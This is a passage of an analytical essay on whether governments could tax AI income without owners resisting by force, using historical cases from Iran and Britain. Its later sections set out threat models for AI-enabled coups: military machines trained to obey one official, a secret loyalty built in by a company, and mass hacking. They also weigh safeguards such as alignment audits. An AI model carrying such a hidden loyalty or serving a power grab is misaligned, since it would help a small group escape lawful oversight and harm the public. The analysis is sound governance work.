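Two of these forces would not help in a post-labour economy, because a plague can't raise wages if nobody needs workers, and a collapsed state can't pay anyone an income. But sharing AI income doesn't require levelling on this scale. A tax of one third would still leave owners vastly richer than everyone else, so Scheidel's history is more of a reason to doubt that equality is achievable than to doubt that everyone could have enough to live on.

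Waldenström (2024), in *Wealth and History*, finds that wealth in Western countries became less concentrated over the past century and has stayed that way in Europe. He doubts that this required wars or progressive taxes, and gives more weight to institutions that helped ordinary households build up wealth. He notes that most wealth is now in housing and pensions, which low- and middle-wealth households predominantly hold. This is good evidence that wealth can spread without bloodshed, but those households mostly paid for their homes and pensions out of wages, so a country without wages would have to give people the assets.

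### Taxes and the mass army

In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the political scientists Scheve and Stasavage studied top tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. They conclude that neither democracy nor high inequality is enough to make governments tax the rich heavily. The large increases came with mass mobilisation for war. Between 1913 and 1920, the average top income tax rate rose from 4% to 63% in countries that mobilised for the First World War, compared with a rise from 10% to 17% in countries that did not.

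Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to beliefs about fairness. The state conscripted men but not capital, and owners profited from wartime demand, so even people who normally preferred a flat tax could accept that the rich owed something extra. In the British Parliament, such arguments rose from under 6% of claims about fair taxation before the war to 62% during it. Scheve and Stasavage doubt this will happen again, because drones and precision weapons have made mass armies unnecessary.

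Hemel, in *Taxation as Compensation*, suggests that bargaining power may explain wartime taxes on the rich better than fairness does. Governments needed millions of young men, and the poor and middle classes could supply them. He admits that neither explains why the top American rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

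Hemel's version, in which the taxes came from soldiers' bargaining power, is more worrying for a post-labour economy, because an army of machines would remove that power and a better argument would not bring it back. If the taxes came from arguments about fairness instead, campaigners could look for a new argument, for instance that AI companies grew rich on public research and everyone's writing.

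### Iran, 1951 to 1953

Until 1951 the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later British Petroleum, ran Iran's oil industry. The British government owned most of its shares, and Iranians widely thought the company paid them too little. On 1 May 1951 the shah signed a law nationalising the industry, which was the main policy of his new prime minister, Mohammed Mossadegh.

Britain first took the company's case to the International Court of Justice, on 26 May 1951. In July 1952 the judges decided by nine votes to five that they had no jurisdiction, because Iran had accepted the court's authority only over certain treaties and the company's concession was a contract (*Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)*, 1952). The day after the judgment, the prime minister, Winston Churchill, told Parliament that Britain would take "all practical steps" to stop Iran selling the oil (Hansard, 1952).

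The major oil companies boycotted Iran's oil. They controlled the world's tankers and pumped more oil elsewhere, and by September 1951 Iran's oil exports had fallen to zero, according to *The Collapse Narrative* (2019), a history of the American decision to intervene. But the boycott did not bring down Mossadegh. Iran had good harvests, its other exports grew, and an October 1952 estimate found no serious damage to its economy. In 1953 a Japanese tanker took Iranian oil home, and courts in Tokyo refused to let the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company seize it.

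Britain had considered capturing the refinery at Abadan in 1951, but the United States objected. In late 1952 British officials proposed a coup, which President Truman's administration thought too risky. President Eisenhower's administration released money for one in April 1953. On 19 August, army units loyal to the shah and to a former general, Fazlallah Zahidi, captured Mossadegh after a long battle at his house. The United States gave the new government $45 million and used the money to press for an oil agreement. A consortium in which American companies held 40% then took control of Iran's oil.

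Historians disagree about how far the United States acted for the sake of oil. *The Collapse Narrative* argues that officials mainly feared that Iran would fall apart without oil revenue and drift towards communism, and that they never consulted the oil companies in early 1953. Anglo-Iranian didn't get its monopoly back and received only 40% of the consortium. A powerful government may rescue an owner for its own reasons and then keep part of what it recovers.

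### Britain, 1909 to 1911

In April 1909 the British chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed new taxes to pay for old-age pensions and battleships. A "super-tax" would bring the top rate of income tax to about 8%, and landowners would pay a fifth of any future rise in the value of their land. By long custom the House of Lords, where large landowners were powerful, left budgets to the elected House of Commons, but it rejected this one in November by 350 votes to 75.

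The government called an election for January 1910. It lost its majority but stayed in office with the support of Irish and Labour members, and the Lords let the budget through in April. Ministers then set out to end the Lords' veto. King George V privately agreed to appoint enough new lords to outvote the opposition if the government won another election, which it did in December. In August 1911 the Lords gave way by 131 votes to 114 and passed an act that let them delay tax bills by only one month.

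No lord resisted by force. Under the formula at the start of this section, fighting a rate of 8% would have made sense only with a better than 92% chance of victory. The land taxes raised very little, and Parliament repealed them in 1920.

If the government had demanded much more, it might not have been able to rely on the army. In March 1914 nearly 60 cavalry officers at the Curragh, a camp in Ireland, said they would rather be dismissed than force the north of Ireland to accept Irish self-government. They were defending the union with Britain rather than their incomes, but many came from the same class as the lords.

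### Who commanded the soldiers

| | Iran | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| What owners stood to lose | The whole business | A small part of their income and land gains |
| Who commanded armed force | The prime minister and the shah, who were rivals | Ministers, with the king's cooperation |
| Foreign state behind the owners | Britain, later joined by the United States | None |
| Outcome | Coup after 27 months | Owners gave way after two elections |

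Mossadegh had put his own supporters in key army posts, but enough units followed the shah to overthrow him. The British lords had neither a rival commander nor a foreign protector to turn to. The cases also differ in how much the state tried to take, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most. Norway later took about three quarters of foreign companies' oil profits without provoking a coup, which suggests that a foreign owner with a powerful home government is not enough by itself to cause one. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, by Acemoglu and Robinson, suggests that the expectation of radical asset reform can make a coup more likely while the reform is under way, citing Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973.

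AI owners have no armies today, and police can enter any of their data centres. At home, an American AI company is in much the same position as the British lords, because the government that taxes it also commands the armed forces. Abroad, its position is closer to that of Anglo-Iranian, whose nationalisation left Iran unable to sell its oil. A small country that nationalised an American data centre would get the chips, but the company could stop supplying new models and the chip maker could stop supplying parts, and the country would then be unable to buy AI. The US government would probably not need a coup to reverse the nationalisation, given that a threat over trade was enough to make Canada drop its digital tax.

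Owners have usually benefited from force that someone else commanded, as in Iran. The main exception is the East India Company, which had its own army. A government that wants to tax AI should therefore worry about its own generals and foreign governments before private robot armies.

### Armies that need nobody's consent

Automation could change who can use force. A coup today needs many people to carry it out and many more to stand aside, and mature democracies almost never have one. With enough AI, a small group might need no human helpers. Hadshar describes three ways such a group could get control of military machines. The machines' makers might train them to obey a particular official instead of the law. A company might build in a secret loyalty to its own leaders, which would be hard to find even with rigorous testing. Or someone with a large lead in hacking might take over or disable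 many machines at once. The force might not need to be large, because a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

States would have such machines too, and more of them. The United States spends roughly $900 billion a year on defence, about 13 times Anthropic's current annualised revenue. In an open fight between a company's machines and the government's, the government should win easily.

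However, this reply works only if the state controls the robots it has bought. Suppose a state has 100,000 armed robots and a company has 1,000. If the company also wrote the software for 60,000 of the state's robots and could turn them against the state, it would have 61,000 robots against 40,000. If three companies had each written the software for a third of the state's robots, a single disloyal company with 1,000 robots of its own would have about 34,000 against 67,000.

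Trammell and Patel raise a different problem with the reply. A tax haven that had outgrown other countries could threaten them militarily if they tried to punish it. Owners would then have a well-armed state on their side, as Anglo-Iranian did.

Human soldiers have not always protected the public either. The officers at the Curragh defied an elected government, and the units in Tehran overthrew one led by Mossadegh. Machines that reliably obeyed the lawful government would have helped Mossadegh, but they would also obey a lawful government that had decided to stop holding elections, unless their makers had trained them to refuse.

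### What would have to change first

Four conditions would have to be met before an owner could seriously consider force. Armed machines would have to work without the people who now load, repair and command them. The owner, or an ally in government, would have to control enough of them to win. The company's data centres would have to keep running after the state cut off their electricity. The rest of the armed forces and other countries would have to stay out of the conflict. No AI company is close to meeting all four conditions. An alliance with a president or a general would meet most of them at once, so it is the most likely route.

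Most proposed safeguards are meant to prevent a few people from gaining control of the machines. Hadshar recommends alignment audits, in which inspectors check what goals a model has picked up in training, and security inside AI companies strict enough that no executive can secretly retrain a model. The Forethought report on AI-enabled coups also recommends that governments buy from several suppliers. These measures seem practical, and nearly everyone with power today has reason to want them, since most would lose out if one rival took over. But Hadshar warns that people in authority could remove a safeguard once it got in their way, so no single president or company should control all of them.

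States could also ban private armed machines and inspect the factories that might make them. Inspectors would have to count ordinary robots too, because a robot that stacks shelves may need only a weapon and new software to become a soldier. If a company's robots doubled in number every year, inspectors who came once a year would find twice as many as on their last visit, or about 4,100 times as many if the robots doubled every month.
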